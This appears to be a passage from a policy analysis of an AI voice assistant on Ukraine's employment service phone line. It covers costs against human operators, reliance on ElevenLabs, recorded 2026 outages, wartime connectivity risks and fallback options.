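In the staffing table, the assistant saves 11 posts if it resolves 25% of calls. The partners haven't published what operators earn, but the assistant is cheaper if employing an operator costs more than about 32,500 hryvnias a month, including taxes and a desk. This break-even point is the same if the assistant resolves 50% of calls, because the bill and the savings both double.

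This calculation understates the assistant's cost because it leaves out conversations that end in a transfer. If all daytime callers had to talk to the assistant first, and the 60,000 it couldn't help each spent a minute with it, the bill would rise by $6,000 and the break-even point would rise to nearly 57,000 hryvnias. Sending it only the calls it is likely to resolve would be much cheaper.

The assistant compares better with human operators at night. With 16,000 calls a month outside working hours, a human line would need about four operators at a time to keep the average wait near 19 seconds, and 18 on the payroll to cover all those hours. The assistant would cost $6,400 a month, which is cheaper if each operator costs more than about 16,000 hryvnias a month. Unlike the operators, though, it can't open files.

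Checking the answers also costs money. If staff reviewed 800 calls a month and spent ten minutes on each, they would need 133 hours, close to one full-time job. Somebody also has to keep the knowledge base up to date. These costs barely grow with the number of calls, so they are much higher per call in a pilot than on a line with 80,000 calls a month.

### Relying on one foreign supplier

ElevenLabs works on the phone line, Diia.AI's voice and AI tutors for the education app Mriia, so a dispute over price, a change in the company's terms or a serious fault could affect several public services at once. The ministry's bargaining position will also weaken as it reduces its human capacity.

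The company's platform had several faults in 2026. On 25 February it was slow and prone to errors for four and a half hours, from late afternoon until after 8 p.m. Kyiv time. Existing conversations kept working, but some new ones that used WebRTC, which carries audio over the web, failed to start, according to ElevenLabs' *Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2026). On 18 August a configuration error stopped a small share of incoming Twilio calls from reaching an agent, according to IsDown's *Inbound Twilio calls experiencing intermittent connection failures* (2026). It isn't known whether the Ukrainian line uses Twilio.

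The slowdown on 26 August is the most instructive of these for a shared platform. ElevenLabs (2026) traced it to a burst of requests involving one account with an unusually large amount of data. The requests overloaded a cache shared by several products, slowing everything that depended on it. No requests failed, but a delay of a few seconds is enough to make a caller think the line is dead. The employment service can't prevent another customer from causing a similar slowdown.

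Between April and October, ElevenLabs had an incident open for 2% to 7% of the hours in each month, according to Pingoru's *ElevenLabs Outage History*. This count includes minor faults in products unrelated to phone calls, so it doesn't measure downtime. The rate is still high enough to plan for, because only the assistant answers the line at night.

If the main language model stops responding, the platform can switch to a backup. ElevenLabs warns that without one, conversations end abruptly. According to ElevenLabs' *LLM cascading*, the default setting provides no backup for a customer's own model, so a government that wants to run its own Ukrainian model would have to explicitly choose a backup from those ElevenLabs hosts.

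No platform setting helps if the platform is unreachable, and the war adds ways for that to happen. Russian attacks on the power grid cause blackouts, and a cyberattack in December 2023 shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, for days. A cloud service's computers can be far from the fighting, but a call still has to get from the caller's phone to the network, and from there out of the country.

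| What fails | What the caller notices | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | A pause, or the call ends | An automatic switch to a backup model |
| ElevenLabs' platform | No answer, or very slow replies | The phone network sends calls to operators by day and to a recorded message at night |
| Power or internet at the contact centre | No operator available | Generators and a second connection, or operators who work from other regions |
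| The link between Ukraine and the cloud | No answer from the assistant | A second route abroad, or a simple recorded menu on a server in Ukraine |
| The caller's mobile network | No signal | Roaming on another Ukrainian network, or a visit to an employment centre |

Neither partner has described the fallbacks for the Ukrainian line. The fallback in the second row is the easiest to get right. The rule that redirects calls has to be stored with the phone company or on the service's own equipment, because a rule stored on ElevenLabs' platform would fail when the platform did. The recorded message should let callers request a callback, or at least give the opening hours.

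To be able to change suppliers, the service should own the phone number, the approved texts, the transfer conditions and a set of test questions with correct answers, in a form that another company could load. It could then try a second supplier on a small share of calls each year and compare the results. The service could also keep enough operators to run the daytime line for a few weeks without the assistant, which would cost more but shorten the queues after alerts.
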